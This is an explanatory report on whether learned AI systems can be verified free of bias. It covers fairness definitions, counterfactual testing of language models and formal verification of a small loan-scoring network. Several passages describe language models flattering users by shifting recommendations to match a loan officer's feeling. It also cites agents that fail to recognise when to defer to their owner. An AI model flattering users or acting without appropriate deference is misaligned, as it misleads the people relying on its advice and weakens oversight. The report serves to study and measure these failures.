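# Can a learned AI system be verified free of a bias, and what should be given up in autonomy to make that possible?

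## What bias, verification and autonomy mean here

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that people wrote. Such systems recognise speech, screen job applicants and estimate the risk a defendant poses. Because people did not write their rules, their biases are not written down either, and some have been serious. Wing (2021), in a review of trustworthy AI, cites recruiting tools biased against women and risk scores in US courts biased against Black people. Verification is the attempt to establish, ideally by proof, that a system has a stated property, in this case freedom from a particular bias. The questions are whether a finite check can establish this for a learned system, and how much of the system's autonomy people should give up where that would make such a check possible.

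This report uses the example of a bank that lends money for house purchases and wants help from a learned system, which it could build in three ways. A *scoring network* takes a fixed list of numbers, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and returns a score. Engineers train it once and don't change it afterwards. An *adviser* is a language model that reads the application as text and gives the loan officer a recommendation. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to gather payslips and bank statements, makes the decision, and writes to the applicant. Whichever it builds, the bank worries that the outcome will depend on the applicant's race or sex.

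These cases are realistic. Loan scoring is a common example in research. For *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers told language models to act as loan officers, gave them profiles that differed only in the stated race, and counted how often the recommended interest rate differed. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) already sent email and managed files on their own.

### What training leaves open

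An engineer who wants to know whether hand-written software uses an applicant's race can read the code. Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *Verification of the learned model* why this doesn't work for machine learning. Traditional proof methods assume that a program's properties follow from how people designed and implemented it, but the design of a learned system determines how it learns, not what it will learn.

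*Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes the mechanism in a form that fits the loan case. For N past applications, xᵢ stands for the features of applicant i and yᵢ for the bank's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Training searches a space Ω of candidate functions for the one, f*, that minimizes the total error L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². People choose Ω, the error formula and the data, but the search determines f*.

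Training can produce a racially biased function even though the formula contains nothing about race. If past loan officers turned down creditworthy Black applicants, a function that reproduces those refusals has a smaller error than one that corrects them, so training favours it. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), which uses mortgage application data, separates disparities caused by such decisions from those caused by real differences in applicants' finances, since the two may call for different remedies. Deleting the race column may not remove the bias because, as Hellström and colleagues point out, other features, such as an area code, can correlate with race strongly enough to stand in for it.

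Reading the finished network doesn't help much. Wing roughly compares a deep neural network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. Somebody therefore has to check what training produced.

### Four meanings of "bias"

The word has several technical uses, and two of them have nothing to do with unfairness.

The most familiar meaning of bias is *unfair dependence on a group*, as when the score changes with the applicant's race or sex although nothing relevant to the loan has changed. A second meaning is any *unintended leaning* in behaviour. A language model may flatter its user, or prefer its own text when comparing answers. At the bank, the loan officer might mention a bad feeling about an applicant, and the adviser might then find reasons to agree.

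Researchers have begun to measure such leanings. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models and nine biases, varying only the human's message while keeping the model and the decision scenario constant. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, had the clearest effect. In seven of the eight models, a message that showed this bias shifted the response further than the placebo comparisons did. *DERELAB* (2026) reports confirmation bias, a reluctance to revise an earlier answer when new information goes against it, in 17 of 19 valid tests, but also that extended step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the bias on one type of problem. The same model can apparently have a bias in one setting and hardly any in another, so anyone checking for bias has to state which setting the check covers.

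The remaining two meanings come from learning theory and statistics. An *inductive bias* is a learner's preference for some hypotheses over others. Hellström and colleagues trace the term to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. They explain that every learner needs such a preference because infinitely many functions fit any set of past loans perfectly, and most of them merely memorise the data. *Statistical bias* is the gap between an estimator's expected guess and the true value, E(g) − t. *How to Shift Bias* connects the two with a model in which statistical bias is zero when the learner has the strongest possible preference for the correct hypothesis, and is at its maximum when that preference is for the wrong one.

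From here on, "bias" means unfair dependence on a group or an unintended leaning. The term still needs a precise definition, because several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict.

### Testing, verification and certification

A formal check starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) labels S, E and Φ. For the bank, S is the scoring network, E is the range of applications it may receive, and Φ might be "changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision". The verifier returns yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, in this case two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but receive different decisions.

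Wing proposes a variant for learned models that replaces the environment with assumptions about data. Her reason applies to the bank's network, which needs to be fair only on the populations of applicants the bank will actually encounter, not on every conceivable one. Someone has to specify those populations in advance. She also notes that verification can cover only what people manage to formalise.

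*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as running the system on a large set of cases, either to find counterexamples or to build confidence. Testing takes less computation than verification, so it can handle much larger networks, but it proves nothing about untested cases. A verification technique must provide a guarantee, which can be Boolean (the property holds, or here is a counterexample) or, where a proof is too hard, statistical (the claim holds up to a stated error).

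In the same survey, *certification* is the process in which a manufacturer shows an authority, before release, that the product meets its requirements. The evidence can include both tests and proofs. A *certificate* is the result of a single successful check, and it specifies the exact property, the inputs or distribution covered, and the strength of the claim.

### How strong is the claim?

"We checked the system for bias" can mean three quite different things, and one experiment shows how much they differ. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. These are *counterfactual pairs*, two inputs that differ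 only in the attribute that should not matter. The researchers gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight language model from Google, and forced it to answer either "approve" or "deny".

**The check found no biased output.** The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). A bank with these figures could truthfully report that it had looked for a racial gap in approvals and found none.

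Yet 22 of the 1,500 pairs received different decisions. In 12 pairs, only the applicant with the White-associated name was approved for a mortgage, and in 10, only the applicant with the Black-associated name was, so the differences nearly cancel in the average. The name changed the outcome in these pairs, possibly for reasons unrelated to race, since language models can also react to harmless changes of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) addresses the baselines that such paired tests need. Whether or not race was the reason, the finding of no bias was true of the average and gave very little information about individuals.

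**Biased outputs are rarer than p, with stated confidence.** This claim needs a distribution to draw cases from, a *judge* (the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as biased) and a formula that turns the number of biased outputs into a bound on their rate. A program in *Lumos* (2025) tests for sex bias this way. It samples 1,000 pairs of prompts that ask a model to complete a sentence for a male and for a female engineer, passes both answers to a judge, and bounds the rate of bias with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.

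The same arithmetic works on the mortgage pairs. If the pairs are treated as independent random draws, 22 differing decisions in 1,500 support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.2% of such pairs would get different decisions. This bound applies to applications made by the researchers' method, not to those from real applicants. *COFT* (2026), which offers its own statistical guarantee, warns adopters not to mistake such a guarantee for total immunity from bias, particularly when the inputs shift.

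**No input in this set gives a biased output.** Here one counterexample is fatal. If "biased" means that the two members of a pair get different decisions, the claim is false for the 1,500 mortgage pairs, 22 times over. Had there been no such pair, it would have been true of those 1,500 and silent about the next one. Proof becomes valuable when the set is too large to run through case by case, say every combination of income and loan amount within given limits. Wing names this as the advantage of formal verification: it settles a property once for a whole domain. (How verifiers manage this for a network is a matter of its own.)

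A proof holds only for the set of inputs it covers, so it isn't always the best of the three claims to ask for. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that proofs about small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs offer much assurance, because nobody can predict all future inputs. A bank might reasonably prefer a 2% bound covering its real applicants to a proof about a small fraction of them.

### Soundness and completeness

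*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. An unsound verifier may certify a scoring network that discriminates, and an incomplete one may fail to certify a fair network.

PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, illustrates soundness. It computes limits guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for a set of inputs. If nothing within those limits violates the property, the network satisfies it for those inputs. The limits may be too loose to decide a given case, but for networks built from ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero), its developers also claim completeness, given enough time.

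As an example of completeness without soundness, Szász and colleagues cite any program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" when it finds none. Such a program never rejects a network that has the property being checked, since there is no counterexample to find, but it will accept some networks that lack the property. SobolBox, an entrant in an annual contest for network verifiers, works roughly this way. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme results, and labels its "holds" answers high-confidence but unsound.

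Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count 55 cases in which the verification tool SobolBox gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The number rose to 437 once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences when they checked counterexamples; no other tool had more than 20. The scoring shows how seriously the field takes such errors, with 10 points for a correct answer and a 150-point penalty for an incorrect one.

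Soundness usually applies only to the network as a mathematical object, but the bank runs it on hardware that rounds numbers. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the mathematical network need not hold for the one the bank runs.

### Three freedoms

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that an assessment of what an agent can do should inform but not determine how much autonomy an organisation allows it. On this view, autonomy is something people can grant or withhold.

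Most published scales of autonomy have a single dimension. The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also presents, rises in five steps from a system that does one automated task to a system that does every task without oversight. A single dimension is too coarse for verification because it combines freedoms that make a system hard to verify in different ways.

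The freedom *to go on learning* makes certificates go out of date. If the bank retrains its scoring network every night, Monday's certificate no longer describes the network in use on Tuesday. According to Seshia and colleagues, either the check must account for future changes in the learner, or somebody must repeat it as the system changes.

If a system is free *to take any input*, a check has to cover more. The scoring network receives perhaps ten numbers, each within known limits, while the adviser receives text, where a first name, a turn of phrase or the address of a church can reveal an applicant's background. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter for a car in city traffic, and free text seems no easier.

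When a system is free *to act without approval*, no one has a chance to catch what the check missed before the system acts. A loan officer can overrule a system that only advises, but an agent can send a refusal letter before anyone reviews it. Bias can also enter at an intermediate step and may not show in the final decisions. For example, an agent may ask some applicants for two extra documents, which leads a few to drop out, and then treat everyone who remains identically.

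The bank also cannot count on the agent to call for help at the right moment. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* carried out sub-tasks by themselves but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people have less control over a system the more autonomy it has.

The bank can restrict one of these freedoms and leave the others. For example, a frozen scoring network could issue refusals without human involvement, and an adviser that reads anything may have no power to act. The bank can even restrict learning before training begins, as Hellström and colleagues suggest, by removing from Ω every function that breaks the fairness requirement, so that training can only choose from the rest.

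A frozen network with ten bounded inputs is a single mathematical function on a limited region, so it may be possible to check its behavior across that whole region. But the network cannot read an applicant's letter explaining two missed payments, ask for a missing payslip, or adapt when the local economy changes. Each freedom the bank takes away leaves less to check, but more of the job goes back to the loan officer or does not get done.

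## Stating a bias precisely enough to check it

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar shares of the Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants from one Florida county and found that both claims were correct; the two sides were using different definitions of bias.

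Nobody can say whether COMPAS is free of bias without first choosing a definition of bias. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines fairness between two groups only relative to a chosen measurement, and adds that other definitions can be just as reasonable. No check can determine whether a system is free of bias in general, so a certificate can cover only one named bias under one stated definition.

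### Definitions that compare groups

For the bank's scoring network, let A be the applicant's group (0 or 1), let Y = 1 if the applicant would default, and let Ŷ = 1 if the network refuses the loan.

*Demographic parity* requires equal refusal rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A bank can meet this condition and still discriminate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that selects unqualified members of a minority so that their failures will justify excluding the minority later. Parity between two groups also doesn't imply parity between their subgroups, so a bank could refuse men and women at the same rate while refusing Black women much more often than White women. But parity rules out some decisions that look fair. If default rates differ between the groups, even a network that predicted defaults perfectly would violate parity.

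Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalized odds* to avoid that problem:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Both groups must face the same risk of refusal among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires this only among those who would repay. A perfect predictor of Y always passes, which is useful as long as Y is trustworthy. But if the bank used its loan officers' past refusals as Y, a network that copied a prejudiced officer exactly would also pass, because its error rates would be zero in both groups.

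Hardt and colleagues prove another limit of equalized odds, which applies to every fairness definition that uses only the joint statistics of decision, group and outcome. Two networks can have identical statistics even though one relies on income and the other on a proxy for race, so no test based only on those statistics can tell them apart.

*Calibration* concerns the network's risk score, R, rather than its decision:

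P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every score r

A calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who gets it, but it may still be crude. Suppose the bank ignores income and scores every applicant by the average default rate of their district. If Black and White residents of each district default equally often, this score is calibrated. But the bank would refuse reliable borrowers because their neighbours often default, and if the districts with high default rates are mostly Black, most of the people it wrongly refuses will be Black too. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on *predictive parity*, which is similar to calibration and requires high-risk ratings to be right equally often in both groups.

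### Why the group definitions conflict

The bank might hope to satisfy all of these definitions at once. Chouldechova shows why it usually can't, using an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the network approves, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers it refuses. The identity follows from counting refusals. The network correctly refuses a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of mistaken to correct refusals, gives the fraction of the group refused by mistake. Dividing by 1 − p, the fraction who are reliable borrowers, gives FPR.

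Suppose half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 would default, and the network has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group 2.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
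| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group 1 is four times as likely to be refused as one in group 2, even though refusals are equally likely to be correct in both groups and the network misses the same share of defaulters in each. To lower the refusal rate for reliable borrowers in group 1 to 5% without missing more defaulters, the bank's refusals would have to be correct about 94% of the time in that group and 80% of the time in the other. The network also fails demographic parity, since it refuses half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

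*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 default in each group. The second is that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that repayers do too. All three conditions can hold only if both groups default at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

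A short calculation shows why. Let u be the average score of defaulters and v the average score of repayers. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, the share who default, so pu + (1 − p)v = p, or (1 − p)v = p(1 − u). If two groups have the same u and v but different values of p, the only solution is v = 0 and u = 1, which is perfect prediction. Tolerating small differences doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

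The theorems apply to human loan officers as much as to networks, but each definition can still be met on its own. Hardt and colleagues show how to turn any existing score into decisions with equalized odds by adjusting the thresholds for each group, with some randomness where necessary. But two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because of their race. A bank that uses this method can be certified for equalized odds but will fail a test with counterfactual pairs. Unless the law already specifies which standard to meet, the bank has to choose between them before anyone starts checking.

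### Definitions that compare individuals

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Their condition, *individual fairness*, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where x and y are now two applicants, M(x) gives the probabilities of approval and refusal for x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the applicants are for the purpose of lending. With the simplest choice of D, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have refusal probabilities that differ by at most five percentage points.

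The condition depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public. A tester can also use an existing measure. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, to match prisoners across racial groups, and found that all four models tested violated the condition. But two prisoners can be statistically close by this measure and still differ in the one respect that matters for reoffending. The method in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of distances, but it guarantees similar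 treatment for similar subpopulations rather than for every pair of similar people.

A lender could do harm even with an excellent similarity measure d. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, most members of a minority have low credit scores, and the lender shows everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to drive them away. The lender treats similar people similarly but still loses nearly all its minority customers while keeping most of the others.

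Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask instead what would have happened to the same person had they belonged to another group. A decision is *counterfactually fair* if, for an applicant with features x and group a, and for every alternative group a′ and decision y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for unobserved background causes, and the arrow means "set A to this value". To compute the right-hand side, the analyst infers the likely values of U from what is known about the applicant, changes the applicant's group, and works out everything that would have been different as a result, including the applicant's other features.

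"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even though it never uses race to set prices. This pricing fails the test of counterfactual fairness because changing a driver's race in the causal model also changes the likely colour of the car, and therefore the price.

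The weakness is that somebody has to supply the causal model. If the bank's analysts leave out the influence of race on where people live, a network that relies on postcodes will pass.

Kusner and colleagues also argue that their definition makes the conflict between the group definitions irrelevant. If race affects default, for example through prejudice in hiring, they think the bank should try to predict only the part of default that race does not cause. This removes the conflict, but the bank then has to disregard some losses it will suffer, and its shareholders may not agree that it should.

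### Postcodes and medical bills

Removing the race column from the data satisfies *fairness through unawareness*, the easiest definition of fairness to check and probably the least useful. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over the Apple Card that arose when married couples noticed that the wives had received much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, answered that it did not base decisions on gender, but that could be true without settling whether the credit limits were fair.

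If a network is given applicants' postcodes but not their race, changing an applicant's race can never change its decision, because there is no race field to change. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines separate quantities, each exact enough for a formal verifier. The *weighted symmetric difference* is the share of people whose decision would change if only the race field changed. *Net preference* applies one acceptance rule to the typical features of each group and compares the acceptance rates. The postcode network scores zero on the symmetric difference but may score badly on net preference. A network that uses income may also score badly on net preference, and the bank cannot use a formula to establish that income is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan and a postcode isn't.

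US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of medical need. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered this flaw in a 2019 study, which Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

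The definition of calibration works here if the auditor chooses the right outcome as Y. The scores could pass with cost as Y, but they fail with illness as Y, because people in one group are sicker than people in the other with the same score. Crime prediction has the same problem because, as Kusner and colleagues point out, records show who was arrested, not who broke the law. A specification therefore has to include the formula, the outcome it uses, and a justification for choosing that outcome. A verifier can check the formula but not the justification.

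### Pairs of prompts

The bank's adviser reads applications as text, so a tester who wants to change an applicant's sex has to edit words, and the new wording alone can change the answer. *Compared to What?* measured this effect in the model DeepSeek-R1 using 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, and merely paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

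Researchers have proposed counting a swapped detail, such as a patient's gender, as evidence of bias only if it changes the output more than a paraphrase of similar size does. Heavier rewording causes more changes. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text grew from 5% to 60%. When the researchers repeated an earlier study of medical advice with this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them for emotionally expressive language and none for gender. Comparing a swap with the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt is a weaker safeguard, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded that variation disappeared against the paraphrase baseline.

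The method does find bias in other cases. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about half a unit, a clearly significant shift. The change rarely altered the answer itself, so the model would look much more biased under a specification about probabilities than under one about answers.

A null result against this baseline means only that the swap had no more effect than a paraphrase. The researchers acknowledge this and add that paraphrases which accidentally alter the meaning make real effects harder to detect. If the bank has promised applicants that sex will never change a decision, a null result doesn't show that it has kept the promise. A decision that changes with sex breaks the promise, even if a reworded sentence would have changed it too. The baseline helps identify the cause of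 a change, but the bank needs a separate requirement for stability.

The right baseline depends on what the system is for. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests language models that imitate survey respondents. It changes one field of a profile, such as gender or education, and compares the shift in answers with the difference between real groups in a sample of 263 people. This baseline suits a simulation, which should reproduce such differences. At the bank, however, the difference between real groups in past approvals may be the bias that needs removing.

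A tester can also keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model, which grades answers during training, by pairing the same answer with prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. An answer scored higher with the prompt a model had originally written it for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus rewards a model in training for tailoring its answers to the person's group. A constant preference for one group's prompts would have no effect, because the training method studied compares only answers to the same prompt.

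Some answers should change with the person. In one case from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), raising a patient's weight to 100 kg doubled the recommended starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner. In another, changing a 24-year-old patient from a man to a woman didn't change the answer about the patient's bowel disease. Both responses seem right. Pregnancy matters to many medical decisions, so *Compared to What?* leaves out questions about conditions such as ovarian cancer and measures only whether a model is sensitive to gender, not whether it should be. The bank will also meet such cases. If an applicant's payslips are low because she is on maternity leave, swapping the pronouns produces a man on maternity leave, and it isn't obvious what the adviser should say about him.

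Editing the text also does not produce the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues had in mind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that detect dialect bias by rewriting standard English questions in African American Vernacular English. Anthis and colleagues object to treating such rewrites as tests of counterfactual fairness, because a realistic counterfactual would vary more than the writing style. An applicant who had grown up as a member of another race might have a different job, address and credit history, which rewriting the sentences leaves unchanged.

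### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the standard technical senses. Models cannot achieve unawareness because their training text is full of information about people's groups, and they can infer personal characteristics from writing that never states them. Removing the information would damage the text. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" removes the reason the trip was easy.

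Their main argument is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for these definitions of fairness to work. Group definitions compare rates within a population, and such a model has no single population. They cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the data distributions it might encounter. Individual fairness would need a suitable distance measure for every task, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for every task. Correcting a model for one use can also make it worse for another. For example, a model should ignore gender in lending, but gender is often relevant in medicine. This problem appeared publicly in February 2024, when Google's Gemini diversified the race and gender of people in images even where the prompt specified a historical setting in which nearly all of them had been White men.

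They add that fairness does not *compose*, meaning that two models that are each fair can form an unfair system. This matters for the bank's agent, which may pass a document from one model to another before it decides.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions, designed for general-purpose systems, might avoid the difficulties. "Impossibility" is therefore a strong word for what they show, a mix of logical obstacles and tasks too large to carry out in practice. They also suggest that models might one day follow a general instruction to apply whatever standard of fairness a situation requires, though such a model could reinforce its own blind spots.

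*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a statistical method that adjusts a model's predictions after training so that they meet fairness guarantees for many groups at once, and reports its use with language models. This helps with the number of groups but not the number of uses, and the overview lists fairness that depends on context as an open problem.

The bank's most useful reply is to limit the adviser to one kind of recommendation about one population of applicants. The bank can then count the adviser's errors in each group, as it would for the scoring network. Narrowing the job doesn't make the adviser unaware of race, but unawareness was a poor guarantee anyway. Anthis and colleagues accept that language models can do such conventional tasks, and they recommend evaluation in specific contexts. Their argument is convincing against a claim that a model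 is fair, but it does little to weaken a claim that a model meets a stated definition in a stated use.

### Flattery and political slant

Unintended leanings are harder to specify than unfair dependence on a group, but some of them fit the same mould. If the loan officer mentions her bad feeling about an applicant, flattery could mean that the recommendation changes with the remark:

P(Ŷ = 1 | application, remark) ≠ P(Ŷ = 1 | application)

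A tester can check this with pairs of prompts, as long as the remark carries no information. If the officer mentions that the applicant's employer closed last week, the recommendation should change. Someone has to separate the remarks that carry information from those that don't, and an experienced officer's bad feeling may carry some.

Paired tests can't detect a bias that is the same for everyone. A model that calls every business plan brilliant passes every paired test because it treats all its users alike. To detect this bias, a tester needs an outside standard, such as the scores that independent readers give the same plans. That standard is easy to find for questions with a known answer, but for the quality of a business plan it is only as reliable as the readers' judgment.

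Political slant divides in the same way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* lists political orientation among the user characteristics that should not affect how a model treats people. A tester can check that by changing the party a user claims to support, but a model that gave supporters of every party the same one-sided account of a tax reform would pass this test. To find that slant, the tester has to decide what a neutral account looks like. It might give each side equal space, reflect opinion in the country concerned, or follow economists where they agree. Anthis and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about image searches for "CEO", where the right proportion of women could be half or the proportion among actual local chief executives.

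Each of these standards is precise enough to check, but a model will often meet one and fail another. Narrower requirements are easier to defend. For example, a developer could require that a model refuse requests for campaign speeches at the same rate for two parties. A critic might accept that the model meets this requirement and still reasonably think it writes better speeches for one party.

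## Proving the absence of a bias over a bounded set of inputs

The bank cannot test its scoring network on every pair of applicants, because income can take any value between two limits and so there are infinitely many pairs. A verifier instead calculates with whole sets of inputs. It starts from a *box*, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and works out what outputs the network can produce for inputs inside the box.

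### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the bank's network takes an income x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a group g, which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x + 0.2g − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.8)

score = h₁ − h₂

The bank approves a loan if the score is 0.5 or more. The specification is that, for every x from 0 to 1, the network makes the same decision for g = 0 as for g = 1.

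This specification compares two inputs, so the verifier needs two copies of the network. Both copies take the same income, but one has g = 0 and the other g = 1. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) calls the combined network a *product network*, after a technique that joins two copies of a program to check properties that compare two runs. Its final output is 1 if the copies disagree and 0 if they agree. An ordinary verifier can then check fairness by checking whether this output ever rises above 0.

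The first range is incomes from 0 to 0.6. For g = 0, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. Since x − 0.8 is always negative, h₂ is 0. The score therefore lies between 0 and 0.2, and the network refuses everyone. For g = 1, the same steps give a score between 0 and 0.4, so the network again refuses everyone. This short calculation proves that no decision flips at any income in this range.

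The same method fails for incomes from 0.8 to 1. For g = 0, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The method therefore bounds the score between 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which would mean a refusal, and 1. No applicant in this range scores 0.4, because that figure combines the h₁ of an applicant with an income of 0.8 and the h₂ of an applicant with an income of 1.

One remedy is to cut the range in half. From 0.8 to 0.9, the score is at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and from 0.9 to 1 it is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network always approves. Another is to keep the hidden units' formulas instead of replacing them with numerical bounds. Both units are on throughout this range, so the score is exactly (2x − 1) − (x − 0.8) = x − 0.2, which runs from 0.6 to 0.8. For g = 1, the score is x. The network approves everyone in both groups, so again no decision flips.

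A counterexample lies between the two ranges. At x = 0.7, the score is 0.4 for g = 0 and 0.6 for g = 1, so the network refuses the applicant in group 0 and approves the one in group 1. This pair alone disproves the specification for the full range of incomes. The network approves group 0 at incomes of 0.75 and above, and group 1 at 0.65 and above, so the decision depends on the group at every income from 0.65 up to, but not including, 0.75.

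### Exact solvers, bounds and branching

An *exact solver* treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Either the unit is on and passes its input through unchanged, or it is off and outputs zero. With every choice fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find out whether any input breaks the specification. The two copies of the bank's network contain four ReLUs, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but only four of them occur at any range of incomes:

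| Income | Score for g = 0 | Score for g = 1 | Where the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 2x − 0.8 | Nowhere |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2x − 1 | 2x − 0.8 | From 0.65 to just below 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 1 | x − 0.2 | x | Nowhere |

An *SMT solver* combines logical reasoning about these choices with arithmetic, while a *mixed-integer program* gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. Both kinds of solver discard impossible combinations early where they can. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so exact solvers on their own suit small networks.

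*Bound propagation* avoids most of these choices. It computes limits for each layer from the limits for the layer before, as the hand calculation did. Plain intervals are fast but lose the connection between h₁ and h₂, which both depend on the same income. More precise methods carry linear formulas from layer to layer. That is easy if a unit is always on or always off, but a unit that could be either needs an approximation. Khedr and Shoukry describe a common one, which encloses the unit in a triangle. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

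y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

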